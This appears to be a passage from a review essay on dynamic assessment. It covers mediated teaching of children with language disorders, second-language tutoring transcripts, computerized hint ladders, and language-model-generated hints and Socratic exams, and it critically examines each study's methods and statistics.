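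Kester, Peña and Gillam (2001), in *Outcomes of Dynamic Assessment with Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Students*, gave preschool children direct instruction, mediation or a mixture of the two. All three groups named more pictures afterwards, while an untaught group did not, and mediation and the mixture produced larger gains than direct instruction. That is good evidence for mediation as teaching, but help that raises every child's score equally does not help an assessor tell the children apart, just as it does not help predict school marks.

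To check the ratings, Petersen scored the children again from 16 recorded sessions. His overall rating matched the examiner's in 88% of cases, and the two agreed in 94% of cases on whether a child had a disorder. If each rater had flagged a quarter of the children at random, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time, so 94% is about five sixths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. As with the recordings of Feuerstein's method, both raters scored the same lesson, but the stricter rules should have led another examiner to teach in much the same way.

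A harder problem is that the ratings may not measure learning. Before any teaching, the children with a disorder scored an average of about 4 points on the first retelling and the others about 11 (the average final score minus the average gain). Some difference was inevitable, because the researchers had used the retelling of another story to decide who had a disorder. An examiner who had just heard a child struggle through the first story had a strong clue to the diagnosis, and could have rated that child's learning ability lower partly because of it. The researchers compared final scores, gains, ratings and teaching time as predictors, but not the first score, so it is unclear how much the lesson added. Peña's word-learning study was better protected against this bias, because clinicians taught a different class from the one they had tested before the lessons.

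The time a child takes and the effort the mediator makes can also be misleading signs of difficulty learning language. Mann, Peña and Morgan (2014), in *Exploring the use of dynamic language assessment with deaf children*, gave scripted lessons on grouping words into categories to two children who used American Sign Language, for which therapists have few tests. They reasoned that a child who takes longer to finish the same script may have trouble learning language. The two children differed in pace and in how much effort they required from the mediator. But one of them had a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and inattention can also slow a child down.

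### Accuracy outside the original samples

A result of 10 out of 10 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rating that catches 80% of children with a disorder on average would still catch all ten in about one in nine studies. Petersen and colleagues also chose their cut-off scores to fit the same 42 children they then classified, and they call for a test on new children.

Several researchers have since followed this up with a narrative test called DYMOND. Clark (2019), in *The Cross-Validation of the Classification Accuracy of a Dynamic Assessment*, found good to excellent diagnostic sensitivity and specificity, and again found that modifiability and the score after teaching were the most predictive. Meek (2023), in *Examining the Validity of a Dynamic Assessment of Narrative Language*, reported that many examiners could give the test as intended and score it reliably, and supplied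 preliminary norms. Petersen, Konishi-Therkildsen and colleagues, in *Accurately Identifying Language Disorder in School-Age Children Using Dynamic Assessment*, report sensitivity and specificity above 90%, and ratings that did not differ meaningfully between demographic groups. Clark is a co-author of that last paper, so the three studies are not fully independent. Still, Meek's result is evidence against the suspicion that the method works only for its inventors.

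Even an accurate test produces many false alarms when most of the children tested have no disorder. Suppose 70 of 1,000 pupils have one, and a therapist uses the single overall rating with the accuracy Petersen and colleagues found after one session. The rating would flag all 70, along with about 116 of the other 930, so only 38% of the flagged children would have a disorder. That percentage would be much higher among children whom teachers had already referred. A storytelling form from Leibniz-ZAS, a linguistics institute in Berlin, instructs clinicians to suspect a disorder if modifiability is low and not to suspect one if it is high. The word "suspect" is suitably cautious, particularly if the clinician is testing a whole class.

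### Quick screening and the case for prompts

The case for graduated prompts is also strongest with whole classes. Petersen and colleagues estimate that one version of Peña's storytelling assessment, from 2014, takes about 70 minutes over three sessions, plus an hour to transcribe and analyse the stories. They cite a survey of Michigan therapists who assessed bilingual children, none of whom reported using dynamic assessment. A list of prompts is quicker to learn and to give, and it can also distinguish between groups. In a 2012 study that Petersen and colleagues describe, Hasson, Camilleri and others found that the amount of prompting, like the score after teaching, separated 12 bilingual children who were receiving therapy from 14 who were not.

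Errors also have different consequences in screening. If the prompts miss what Lucía can do, she gets an unnecessary longer assessment, and the clinician who gives it can find out about the umbrella. The prompts only have to avoid passing children who have a disorder, because nobody will assess those children again. The designer can therefore set the cut-off low enough to flag doubtful cases.

Suppose a school gives 300 pupils a ten-minute set of prompts, which takes 50 hours. If the prompts flag 60 children, giving each of them the full 70-minute assessment takes another 70 hours, for a total of 120. Giving all 300 pupils the full assessment would take 350 hours, but a single 25-minute session like Petersen's would take 125. Compared with that shorter session, the prompts would save only five hours, and their remaining advantage is that they need less training and judgement.

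Published procedures lean towards scripts. Bamford, Masso and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic assessment of communication disorders*, reviewed 65 papers on children's communication and found that 55% of the assessments set the amount of teaching in advance, 60% scripted the teaching, and 54% taught through prompts or cues. These figures cover only published research, and therapists may well improvise more in practice. Bamford and colleagues also ask researchers to describe their assessments more openly, since a clinician who reads only that a study used "mediation" can't tell which parts of the lesson she is free to change.

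## Second-language tutoring: help negotiated with the learner

Researchers who study second-language learning often publish transcripts, so readers can see what the tutor said instead of relying on a word like "mediation". Much later work builds on the transcripts in *Negative Feedback as Regulation and Second Language Learning* (Aljaafreh and Lantolf, 1994), a study of three women learning English at the University of Delaware. Aljaafreh, their tutor, did not prepare a set of corrections for any essay and usually started with vague help, as interactionist examiners do.

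A placement exam had put all three women in the same class. Aljaafreh and Lantolf call them N, who spoke Spanish, F, who spoke Portuguese, and Y, who spoke Japanese. Every week for eight weeks, each woman wrote an essay in class and had a tutorial of 30 to 45 minutes. In the tutorial, she first read her essay alone, looking for mistakes, while Aljaafreh did something else. Then they went through it together sentence by sentence.

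### Two learners with the same mistake

N had written "preparing my travel to USA". Aljaafreh asked whether she saw anything wrong, and she didn't. He asked for a better word than "travel", and she gave him "trip". He then told her that something was also wrong with the article and asked whether she knew articles. She said yes, but when he asked for the right one she offered "to" and then "it", so he listed "the", "a" and "an". She tried putting "the" before "trip". He told her that "my trip" was fine and asked which article goes with "USA". She repeated all three, then doubtfully suggested "the", and he read the phrase aloud with "the USA". She then worked out the rule herself and told him that "USA" needs an article.

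F had also left out "the" before "US". When Aljaafreh read her sentence aloud and asked whether there was something else in it, she said, "To the."

A teacher marking the essays would have taken off the same mark for F and N. Aljaafreh and Lantolf conclude that F almost had control of the article and N was a long way from it. This comparison is a good argument for giving help during an assessment but a weak one for improvising that help, since a fixed sequence of hints would also have shown that N needed far more help than F.

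N's guesses of "to" and "it" suggest that she didn't know which words are articles. The ladder would have missed this smaller detail, but Aljaafreh noticed it and listed the articles for her. A scripted hint about the article would have told her very little, and the large number of hints she needed would have reflected her knowledge of grammatical terms as well as her English.

He did something similar with Y, who had written, "After I will study in Boston for nine months, I'll return my country." Before working on the missing "to", he asked whether "after" referred to the previous paragraph or to the nine months, a question nobody could have scripted without reading her essay.

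### A scale from the transcripts

Aljaafreh and Lantolf listed the kinds of help that had come up in the tutorials and arranged them from implicit to explicit. The invented examples below apply the scale to N's "my trip to USA".

| Level | What the tutor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Asks the learner to find her errors alone | "Read it through first." |
| 1 | Sits down to work with her | He says nothing about errors |
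| 2 | Reads the sentence with her | He reads it aloud |
| 3 | Suggests that something may be wrong | "Is this sentence all right?" |
| 4 | Turns down wrong guesses about the error | "No, 'preparing' is fine." |
| 5 | Narrows down the place | "Look at 'to USA'." |
| 6 | Names the kind of error | "It's about the article." |
| 7 | Identifies the error | "You've left out an article." |
| 8 | Turns down wrong corrections | "No, not 'a'." |
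| 9 | Gives a clue | "There is only one USA." |
| 10 | Gives the answer | "To the USA." |
| 11 | Explains it | "Names with 'States' in them take 'the'." |
| 12 | Gives more examples | "The UK, the Netherlands." |

Level 1 counts as help because a tutor's presence can be enough for a learner to find an error. In one tutorial, N said that she had found no errors on her own, then corrected a preposition as soon as she read the essay aloud to Aljaafreh. Y saw the mistake in a phrase only after he asked whether it was right, and remarked, "But I don't notice by myself."

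The scale resembles one of Ann Brown's hint ladders, but Brown's examiners gave prepared hints in a fixed order, whereas Aljaafreh and Lantolf derived their levels from tutoring that had already taken place. Aljaafreh could skip levels or hold back help, and a learner could change what he did next by interrupting him. Levels 4 and 8 occur only when the learner guesses wrongly, so a talkative learner and a silent one can have the same difficulty but quite different records.

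Assigning the levels also takes judgment. When Aljaafreh asked Y whether anything was wrong in her phrase, he and Lantolf counted the question as level 3. When he asked F whether there was something else in her sentence, they counted only levels 1 and 2, although F could easily have taken the question as the same hint. They don't report having a second person code the transcripts.

### Progress in the help a learner needs

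Aljaafreh and Lantolf looked for two signs of learning. The usual one was fewer mistakes in later essays. The other was the learner needing less explicit help with the same kind of mistake.

F's trouble with verbs shows why they wanted both. In her first tutorial, she had written "I can't lived in the house", and Aljaafreh had to tell her that the past of "can" is "could". Later in the same session they reached "can't went". This time he only had to direct her to the verb and its tense, and she produced "could" and then "go". A week later she wrote "couldn't took". She had got "could" right without help, and she changed "took" to "take" once he mentioned the verb. Someone who only marked the essays would have seen three errors in a row. In later essays she wrote "could not ask", and in the last one she extended the pattern to "would try".

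They also graded each learner's control of a grammatical feature from 1 to 5. A learner at level 1 can't notice or correct the error even with help. At level 2 she notices it but can't correct it, at level 3 she corrects it with help, and at level 4 she needs little or no help. At level 5 she usually gets it right and catches her own slips.

The transcripts can't show that the tutoring caused the improvement. The women also had five English classes a week and were living in the United States. Six other students in the full study got either explicit or implicit correction, but the 1994 article leaves out their results. Aljaafreh and Lantolf say they chose not to run a controlled experiment because they thought it would hide the processes they wanted to observe.

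### The argument that help is part of the ability

Lantolf and Matthew Poehner later developed a more general defence of negotiated help. In *To correct or to cooperate*, Poehner and Leontjev (2020) explain that it starts from the idea that people never act entirely without help. They think with words and ideas they got from others, and they use whatever and whoever is around them. On this view, a test taken alone is also a social arrangement, but the help is not visible.

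Poehner and Lantolf (2021), in *The ZPD, Second Language Learning, and the Transposition ~ Transformation Dialectic*, also object to the idea that a tester uncovers a learner's hidden potential. They connect it with the 1978 English version of Vygotsky, which has "potential development" where a 2011 translation has "possible development". They think that people create abilities by working together, and that development includes changes in the help a learner needs. A tester therefore has to describe the help along with the ability. If the tester fixes the help beforehand, a learner who needs something else will look less able than she is, and nobody will find out what she needed.

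Poehner and Lantolf use N as their example. She made many mistakes with both articles and tenses when she worked alone. But her average level over several tutorials was 4.3 for articles and 2.6 for tenses, because she corrected articles after slight hints and often needed explicit help with tenses. They predict that she will control articles sooner, and advise her teachers to spend longer on tenses and explain them more explicitly.

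They may well be right that performance depends on help, but others could still repeat the assessment. The amount of sugar that dissolves in a cup of water depends on the temperature, so chemists report the temperature too. A tutor can likewise include the help in the report, by writing that F supplies the missing article when somebody reads her the sentence and asks about it. Another tutor could then check this.

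Poehner and Lantolf give advice for N's later teaching, so they need the moderate version of the argument. A more radical version would hold that the help belongs to one particular pair and can't be described in a form that others could use. No second tutor could then contradict the first, but N's class teacher, as a different partner, could also learn nothing from the first tutor's findings.

### What a second tutor would have to reproduce

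Under the moderate version, a second tutor may ask different questions from the first but should reach compatible conclusions about the learner. This is less strict than requiring tutors to follow a script, but a tutor can still fail to meet it.

Language tutoring is convenient for testing it because the learner writes something new every week. Suppose two tutors took N's essays in alternate weeks without seeing each other's notes. At the end, each would rank the four features that Aljaafreh and Lantolf followed (articles, tenses, prepositions and modal verbs such as "can") from the one N controls best to the one she controls worst. Four features can be ordered in 24 ways, so two tutors who ranked them at random would agree completely only once in 24 times. A tutor who gave everybody more help than necessary would make N seem weaker on all four features, but that needn't change their order.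 N would learn during the course, but both tutors would see her throughout it, so her learning would distort the comparison less than if one tutor followed the other.

Neither article describes a check like this. There is some reason to expect disagreement, because a learner's need for help can change greatly within days. Poehner and Lantolf's table for N's tenses includes two episodes from the third week. In the first, Aljaafreh made fourteen moves, reached level 12 on the scale of help, and gave her the answer himself. In the second, she corrected the verb after he had only sat down with her. She was at level 1 of the five levels of control in the first episode and level 4 in the second. A tutor who had seen only the first would have given her teacher very different advice from one who had seen only the second.

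Erlam, Ellis and Batstone (2013), in *Oral corrective feedback on L2 writing*, questioned whether learners come to need less help, as expected. They talked with students about the errors in two pieces of writing, giving some students graduated help like Aljaafreh's and telling the others the correct form and the rule for each error. According to Poehner and Leontjev, the students who got graduated help didn't need steadily fewer prompts, either within a session or from one session to the next. Erlam and colleagues therefore doubted that the longer conversations were worth having.

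Lantolf and Aljaafreh (1995), in *Second language learning in the zone of proximal development*, had already argued that development includes backsliding. In reply to Erlam and colleagues, Lantolf, Kurtz and Kisselev (2016), in *Understanding the revolutionary character of L2 development in the ZPD*, re-examined all of Aljaafreh's data and found a general trend towards less help, with many reversals from session to session. Treating backsliding as part of development makes the theory harder to refute, since a fall in the need for help counts as progress and a rise counts as a normal setback. Lantolf and colleagues do set one limit, reporting that learners who slip back don't return to the beginning, where they needed the most explicit help.

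N's work on tenses nearly breaks that limit. The week after she corrected the verb with hardly any help, Aljaafreh had to give her the answer again and explain it, and her control was back at level 1. "Tense" covers many forms, so she may have been struggling with a new one. If so, the average of 2.6 combines several abilities, and teachers would need a more detailed report.

### Comparisons with other kinds of help

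The experiments that compare negotiated help with something else are small, and they differ in what the something else was.

Nassaji and Swain (2000), in *A Vygotskian Perspective on Corrective Feedback in L2*, tutored two Korean learners on English articles. One got negotiated help, which began implicitly and became more explicit until she responded correctly, while the other got the same sorts of help in random order. The learner with negotiated help did worse on the first solo test, improved during the tutoring, and outperformed the other learner on the last test. With one person in each condition, there is no meaningful effect size, and the result could reflect a difference between the two learners.

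The comparison also can't show whether tailored help works better than scripted help. Nassaji and Swain took the order of their negotiated help from Aljaafreh and Lantolf's scale, so they were using a description of improvised conversation almost as a hint ladder. Random help is a weak comparison, because a learner may get the full answer before she has had time to think, or a vague hint after she has heard the answer. Even if the result held up with many learners, it would support giving hints in a sensible order, which Brown and Guthke also did.

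*The Differential Diagnostic Affordances of Interventionist and Interactionist Dynamic Assessment* (Nassaji, Kushki and Rahimi, 2021) compares what each approach reveals about a learner, which is a more relevant question for assessment. The researchers randomly assigned five Farsi speakers who had persistent trouble writing arguments in English, three to interactionist sessions and two to interventionist ones. They analysed the transcripts using a model that divides an argument into its parts, and concluded that the interactionist sessions could give a more nuanced picture of what the learners were ready to do with each part.

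This is plausible, since a learner who can talk freely gives the researcher more to interpret, but a nuanced diagnosis may still be wrong. Nassaji and colleagues' finding is qualitative, with no effect size, and five learners are too few to separate the effect of the method from differences between the learners. Researchers could test accuracy by using each diagnosis to predict which parts of the learner's next essay would go wrong, and asking a marker who hadn't seen the diagnosis to check.

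The largest comparison with clear results on both approaches is *The effects of interactionist versus interventionist dynamic assessment models* (Sarabi Asl, Rashtchi and Rezaie, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 30 Iranian undergraduates to two groups of 15, and Sarabi Asl gave every student ten one-hour lessons in spoken English by video call. He used a list of eight steps, from pausing to explaining the error, with the interventionist group and could respond as he liked with the interactionist group. Before and after the lessons, the students took the speaking part of the IELTS English test, which is marked from 1 to 9 on four criteria.

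Some figures in the article's text differ from those in its tables, so the means below come from the tables. The last column shows the difference between the group means after the lessons, divided by the pooled standard deviation.

| Criterion | Tailored help, before and after | Scripted help, before and after | Gap after the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 4.40, 5.70 | 4.56, 4.43 | 1.30 in favour of tailored |
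| Grammar | 4.40, 5.80 | 4.40, 5.00 | 0.85 in favour of tailored |
| Vocabulary | 4.40, 5.03 | 4.16, 4.96 | 0.09 in favour of tailored |
| Fluency | 4.16, 4.19 | 4.70, 6.38 | 2.94 in favour of scripted |

The overall IELTS speaking mark is the average of the four marks. Both groups finished at about 5.2, so neither method was better overall.

Sarabi Asl and colleagues lowered the significance threshold to 0.025 because they were making several comparisons, but the usual correction for four comparisons gives 0.0125, which the advantage in grammar (p = 0.024) doesn't meet. The vocabulary result doesn't show that scripted and tailored help were equal, because it is compatible with anything from a gap of about 0.7 in favour of scripted help to about 0.8 in favour of tailored help.

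The fluency result is very large for ten hours of teaching, though the scripted group was already half a mark ahead at the start. In the transcripts, students who got scripted hints came with notes and ready-made phrases and kept to simple words, which gave the instructor fewer mistakes to correct. Students in the other group tried more difficult words and structures, and hesitated more. The fluency marks may therefore partly reflect how much difficult language the students attempted. Hint counts can mislead in a similar way, because a learner can lower hers by avoiding anything difficult.

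Both kinds of help went wrong at times. When a student in the scripted group pronounced "luck" like "lock", the instructor paused, which was the first step on his list, and the student took the pause as surprise at the opinion being expressed. In the tailored group, a student said, "I saw the Gladiator two times," and guessed that "the" was the mistake. This was a good guess, since the film is called *Gladiator*, but the instructor said that "the" was correct and moved on to the tense. A designer who checks a script can remove an error like that before any learner hears it. Aljaafreh and Lantolf admit that one of N's tutorials might also have led her to give up a correct idea, because Aljaafreh kept questioning her about why she had dropped an "a" when she was right to drop it.

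One man taught both groups, so the results also depend on how good he was at each method. There was no untaught group and no later test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice or how long it lasted. More important for this topic, Sarabi Asl and colleagues used IELTS to measure what the students had learned, but didn't compare how well an examiner could judge each student's ability using each method, which can be poor even when the method teaches well.

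Newer work hasn't yet solved these problems. Mezher Karamallah and Sarkosh (2025), in *Effect of Interactionist and Interventionist Dynamic Assessments*, taught writing for a semester to 54 women at a language institute in Baghdad, with 21 in an interactionist group, 17 in an interventionist group and 16 in a control group. They report that dynamic assessment improved the students' writing. They also say they assigned students at random, but it is unclear how they did so, since they recruited the women from three existing classes. They describe the interventionist help as "targeted interventions based on individual needs", which could equally describe tailored help.

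A convincing experiment would need about 64 learners in each of two groups to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, the same number as for the preschool children. If each learner had ten hours of individual teaching, as in Tehran, that would come to 1,280 hours, and the researchers would need to divide the teaching among several tutors to find out how much the result depends on the tutor.

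## Computer-delivered hints: fixed, rule-based and generated by language models

A computer can give a thousand learners the same hint in the same words, at little extra cost per learner. This removes much of the expense of individual help and all of the variation between tutors who follow a script differently. But a child like Tom would gain nothing if the computer only read him the same four hints more consistently. Whether a program can also fit its help to the learner depends on how it selects hints.

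### Hint ladders on a screen

Poehner favours tailored help, but he and his colleagues turned to scripts when they wanted to test many language learners at once. According to the Center for Language Acquisition's *Computerized Dynamic Assessment of Language Proficiency in French, Russian and Chinese*, a project page from Pennsylvania State University, the team took multiple-choice questions from established exams, added hints, and put everything on a computer "to achieve optimal standardization". Poehner, Zhang and Lu (2015) describe the resulting reading and listening tests in *Computerized dynamic assessment (C-DA)*. Each question has its own prompts, which run from implicit to explicit. The program reports an actual score for what the learner did alone and a mediated score that takes account of the help. It also breaks down the results by the skills each question targets.

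Poehner and Lantolf (2013), in *Bringing the ZPD into the equation*, add a third figure, the learning potential score, based on the gain from the first score to the second. Qin and van Compernolle (2021), in *Computerized dynamic assessment of implicature comprehension in L2 Chinese*, used all three with 67 learners at American universities. Their test covers indirect meaning, such as a refusal without the word "no". In one item, Mike hopes to stay with Lucy, who says that many people live in her dorm and it is full. The learner chooses among five interpretations. After a first wrong choice, the program plays the clip again. After a second, it asks why Lucy talks about her dorm, and after a third, whether she is going to let Mike stay.

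A correct first choice earns 4 points, and a correct second, third or fourth choice earns 3, 2 or 1. The actual score counts only first choices, while the mediated score counts them all. With 24 items, the maximum is 96, and

learning potential = (2 × mediated score − actual score) / 96

The formula can give a learner who needs help a higher score than one who doesn't. An item that a learner solves at once adds 4 to the numerator, but one that she solves after a single prompt adds 6, because its 3 points count twice and nothing is subtracted. A learner who missed every item and then corrected each one after the first prompt would get 1.5, while a learner who needed no help would get 1.0. Qin and van Compernolle warn that the score is not very informative about people who already do well alone. They also found almost no correlation between actual scores and learning potential (0.13), and infer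 that solo performance can't predict who is ready to benefit from teaching. The correlation is low partly because the formula gives more points for a mistake corrected after one prompt than for a right answer.

The figures are more useful for comparing learners who start at the same level. The last column below, added to Qin and van Compernolle's data, shows the mediated score expected if a learner ignored the prompts and guessed among the untried options, which earns an average of 1.5 points on each item missed at first.

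| Learner | Course | Actual score | Mediated score | Learning potential | Mediated score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P10 | elementary | 44 | 77 | 1.15 | 63.5 |
| P76 | advanced | 44 | 66 | 0.92 | 63.5 |
| P58 | advanced | 52 | 81 | 1.15 | 68.5 |
| P36 | advanced | 60 | 72 | 0.88 | 73.5 |

P10 and P76 look identical on an ordinary test, but the prompts clearly helped P10. P76 did about as well as a guesser would have, and P36 slightly worse. A learning potential of 0.92 doesn't suggest that the help failed completely, so a teacher would need the last column, or something like it, to see that P76 and P36 got nothing measurable from the prompts. Qin and van Compernolle suggest that a learner with a low score may need a different form of help. Their program offered no other form, so it could show that the hints didn't suit P36 but not what would.

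They answer the worry about guessing by pointing out that learners needed fewer attempts as the test went on. According to earlier research, the second half, on indirect opinions, should have been harder, but learners did better on it. This is some evidence that they learned from the prompts, though everyone got prompts, so they might have improved as much just by getting used to the questions.

### Recording every move

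Resing's group in Leiden gave children physical pieces to place on an electronic board that can sense them. In *Process assessment in dynamic testing using electronic tangibles*, Veerbeek, Vogelaar and colleagues (2019) tested 253 Dutch children aged about eight, more than three times as many as in Resing and Elliott's *Dynamic testing with tangible electronics* (2011). Each child saw six puppets that changed according to a rule and had to build the seventh. The board gave instructions and standard help through a loudspeaker and logged each piece as the child put it down, whereas a multiple-choice question shows only which option a learner picked.

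The log recorded details that a human examiner would struggle to note while talking to a child, such as whether the child grouped the pieces while building and how long each puppet took. The researchers also analysed how the children explained their solutions. These measures were all related to the children's school results in mathematics and reading, but the amount of help a child had needed in training predicted those results best. The detailed record therefore added less than one might hope to the hint count, which Brown and Campione were already using in the 1980s. Veerbeek and colleagues think the records are valuable but need more research before anyone can interpret them confidently. Elliott and colleagues similarly think that scripted dynamic testing in general has helped psychologists learn a good deal about how children solve problems but has yet to guide the teaching of particular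 children.

The procedure is also long. Veerbeek and colleagues saw each trained child for four half-hour sessions, two for training and one each for the pretest and posttest. Veerbeek and Vogelaar (2025), in *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs*, dropped the two tests and kept only the training. They gave 66 pupils, aged about eleven, a standard set of graduated prompts and recorded the number and type of hints each pupil needed. These scores correlated moderately to strongly with teachers' estimates of how much instruction the pupils needed and with standardized tests of mathematics and reading. Pupils placed in different categories based on their hints also differed in their instructional needs and test results.

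This is encouraging for a school with little time, but 66 pupils are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If the true correlation were about 0.5, a sample of that size could easily give anything from 0.3 to 0.66. Agreement with teachers is also hard to interpret, because teachers know their pupils' test results and may base their estimates on them. The correlations also don't show whether the hints add anything to what the school already knows. Without the final test, the school doesn't find out whether pupils can solve new problems alone a week later.

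### Choosing a hint from the mistake

A program can go further and let a fixed rule choose the hint from the learner's error, as Randall and Urbanski's Spanish exercise does. Other programs fit the hint to the question. *The effectiveness of computerized listening dynamic assessment* describes a test for 112 low-level university learners, whose designers identified the listening skills each question requires and based the hints on those skills. Learners who took it went on to do better than a group who took an ordinary test, both on a similar test and on a harder one. But two learners who failed a question for different reasons would still get help with the same skills.

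The tablet test in Touw, Vogelaar and colleagues (2019), *Progression and individual differences in children's series completion after dynamic testing*, responds to the answer itself. A child sees six boxes of geometric figures and builds the seventh, choosing its shape, colour, size, number and position. The first three prompts are the same for every child who needs them:

1. Look at the row again and think about what you have to do.
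2. Look at what changes and what doesn't, paying attention to shape, colour, size, number and place.
3. The tablet points out which of these features change in this row.

For the fourth prompt, the tablet compares the child's figure with the correct one and points out only the parts that are wrong. If only the size is wrong, it points out the size.

A child can build 144 answers from three shapes, four colours, two sizes, one or two figures and three positions, and 143 of them are wrong. An answer can be wrong in 31 combinations of these features, but one instruction to the computer covers them all, so nobody had to write a separate hint for each mistake. The help is therefore repeatable as well as contingent on the child's mistake.

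The 80 children who got this training went from solving 43% of the items to 59%, while 84 children who did mazes and dot-to-dot puzzles went from 42% to 44%. Scores before and after correlated at 0.74 in the untrained group but only 0.35 in the trained group, so a child's first score was a much weaker predictor of their rank after training. This is roughly what Vygotsky would have expected, though the study can't separate the gain due to the fourth prompt from the gain due to the three that every child could get.

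A rule of this kind compares answers without any information about the reasons for them. Suppose the size changes every second box and the other features every third. One child gets the size wrong because she thinks everything changes every third box, and another because he tapped the wrong picture. The tablet highlights the size for both. He corrects his slip, while she changes the size because it was highlighted and still has the wrong rule for the next row.

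Randall and Urbanski's exercise has a similar gap. Their program treats *dormirá* as a mistake about who is sleeping, but Spanish also uses that form with *usted*, the polite word for "you". A student with *usted* in mind has the right person but the wrong level of politeness, and a prompt about the subject would make her recheck something she believes is right. The designers could add a rule for this, but the program would still need a way to tell her from a student who had mixed up "you" and "she", because both type the same word.

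Programmers have partly automated the search for unforeseen mistakes. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (Jangra and Muresan, 2025) describes systems that store many earlier attempts at a problem, find the one closest to the learner's, and suggest a step from there toward a solution. These systems work best for programming and other subjects with formal rules, and they need good data. They would not help Tom, because his green card doesn't show why he chose it.

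Touw and colleagues asked the children why they had chosen their answers, and used the replies to study their reasoning. Tom could have mentioned his card game, but a tablet that follows fixed rules about shapes and colours could not have used the remark.

### Hints that a language model writes

A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given, can respond to a remark that no designer anticipated. Jangra and Muresan tested whether this ability improves its hints. They compared 18 freely available models on automatic measures of hint quality and chose Mistral-Small, which had the best overall score, for a study with people. The model wrote static hints from the question, the correct answer and its own earlier hints. For dynamic hints, it also received the learner's wrong answers.

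In one session, a participant was asked which kingdom of living things *Candida* and *Trichophyton* belong to, and answered "worms". The first hint directed attention to the kingdom, because worms are not a kingdom. When the participant next answered "bacteria", the model linked the organisms to athlete's foot and thrush, and the participant correctly answered "fungus". A designer could have written both hints in advance, but would have had to anticipate the answer "worms".

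The 41 participants were mostly graduates in their twenties. Each answered ten science questions without hints, ten with static hints and ten with dynamic hints. The order of the two hint conditions varied. Participants could ask for up to four hints and make up to five attempts per question. They averaged 6.36 correct answers without hints, 7.61 with static hints and 7.88 with dynamic hints.

The clearest sign that the model adapted came from hints that people requested straight after a wrong answer. The next attempt was correct 31.32% of the time after a dynamic hint and 24.19% after a static one. Jangra and Muresan take this as evidence that dynamic hints adapt to learners' responses, but the samples are small. They report 109 hints that led directly from a wrong answer to a right one, and the only whole numbers that fit this total and both percentages are 57 of 182 dynamic hints and 52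 of 215 static ones. The seven-point difference then has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 16 points. Each participant contributed several hints, and an interval that accounted for this would probably be wider.

Some of the difference may also come from hints that gave too much away. Participants said that 18% of the dynamic hints revealed the answer, compared with 15% of the static ones. The model generated four static hints at once, so it could spread the information across them. When it generated a dynamic hint, it had no information about how many would follow, and the hint tended to lead directly to the answer. One dynamic hint described a medication that "starts with 'a'" and treats headaches. A learner who types "aspirin" after that hint has shown little about what she knows. Budoff's objection to improvising examiners also applies to hints that a model improvises.

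Preferences split almost evenly. Twenty of the 41 participants found static hints more helpful for answering, and 23 thought dynamic hints had improved their knowledge of the questions more. Satisfaction ratings for individual hints did not differ significantly. Participants valued the wider background in static hints and the directness of dynamic ones, and Jangra and Muresan suggest combining the two. Mistral-Small is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so a stronger model might be better at hiding the answer.

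Jangra and Muresan were studying how to help people learn, not how to measure them, and a tester would face two further problems. The first is that two learners who use the same number of hints may get very different amounts of help. On a question about the energy needed to remove an electron from an atom, one hint told the learner to think about removing an electron, which repeats the question. Another said that the term involved "ionization", which all but gives the answer. Software can't yet reliably detect hints that give the answer away. Of the hints that participants thought had done so, a search for the answer's exact wording found only 7.5%, and a language model acting as judge found 18.3%.

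The second problem is that the program has to judge whether a free answer is right. Jangra and Muresan used another language model for this, which agreed with human labels on 88.95% of 697 answers from a pilot study. One of its mistakes was to reject "OH⁻" when the expected answer was "hydroxide ions", which means the same. A learner whose correct answer is rejected gets hints towards something she has already said, much as Tom did. If the errors are independent, about 69% of people who give ten answers will have at least one misjudged. Poehner's group and Qin avoided this by using multiple-choice questions, but they learned less from each answer.

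### The Socratic test

*The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (Mikhelson, 2026) proposes using a language model to conduct the examination itself. Mikhelson, an engineer at Northwestern University, built a system in which a student types answers to a model's questions and can also draw, calculate or write code. The questions get harder as the student succeeds. When the student struggles, the model gives help in its own words but in Brown and Campione's fixed order: a general nudge to rethink, a cue towards the missing idea, a narrow prompt at the point of failure, and finally the missing knowledge itself. The conversation then continues.

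The points for one exchange are

points = discount for hints × value of the answer

An answer's value depends on how demanding the question was and how well the student connected ideas. An instructor might set the discount factor at 1.0 for no hints, 0.8 for one, and 0 once the model has had to supply the knowledge. With these factors, an answer worth 10 points earns 8 after one hint. Each topic and difficulty level has a maximum number of points, so a student can't make up for weak reasoning by answering many easy questions.

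Mikhelson dismisses the complaint that students get different conversations. He argues that adaptive tests on computers already give candidates different questions and remain fair because everyone has to meet the same standard. But designers of adaptive tests usually try the questions on many people beforehand, so they know how hard each one is and can put all the candidates on one scale. A question or hint that a model has just written hasn't been tried on anyone. The Socratic test relies on the model's own classification of how demanding the question is.

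Mikhelson's evidence for the test consists of students' opinions and instructors' remarks. In spring 2026, he tried it in three university courses and surveyed 98 students. Just over half said that they had felt less stress than in a written exam, and more than 80% agreed that the model understood their answers and pushed them appropriately when these were incomplete. An instructor described a student who had taken the positive direction from an arrow in a diagram, while the model assumed that right was positive. A short exchange cleared up the difference. On a written paper, the student might have lost marks for a sensible reading of the question. This case shows that a model can recognise such a reading, but not how often it would miss one.

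These reports don't support Mikhelson's claim that the design ensures "unprecedented measurement reliability". The main safeguard is a check on the grading, in which the instructor first scores the 20 most ambiguous answers as examples for the model. The model then grades 15 more, and can grade the whole class if the instructor disagrees with no more than one of those grades. A model that agreed with the instructor only 80% of the time would pass that check in about one attempt out of six, and it gets another attempt, with more examples, whenever it fails. The instructor also sees the model's grade before judging it, which makes agreement more likely.

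Even a stricter check would cover only the scoring, as a second rating of a recorded session does. Mikhelson calls for controlled studies that compare the test with oral and written exams.

### Testing the model as an examiner

Researchers can test the repeatability of a model's help more easily than that of a person's. A human examiner can't repeat a first session with Tom, but a researcher can save a session up to Tom's wrong answer and have the model continue from that point 20 times. Teachers could then rate how explicit each continuation was, perhaps on Aljaafreh and Lantolf's scale. If the second hint is a vague nudge in some runs and nearly the answer in others, a count of that model's hints means little.

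Models usually choose their words partly at random. A tester can turn off much of that randomness, but learners who type similar answers in different words, such as "bacteria" and "some kind of bacteria?", may still get different hints. A company may also replace the model behind its service between one year's exam and the next. Jangra and Muresan used downloadable models partly because these stay the same.

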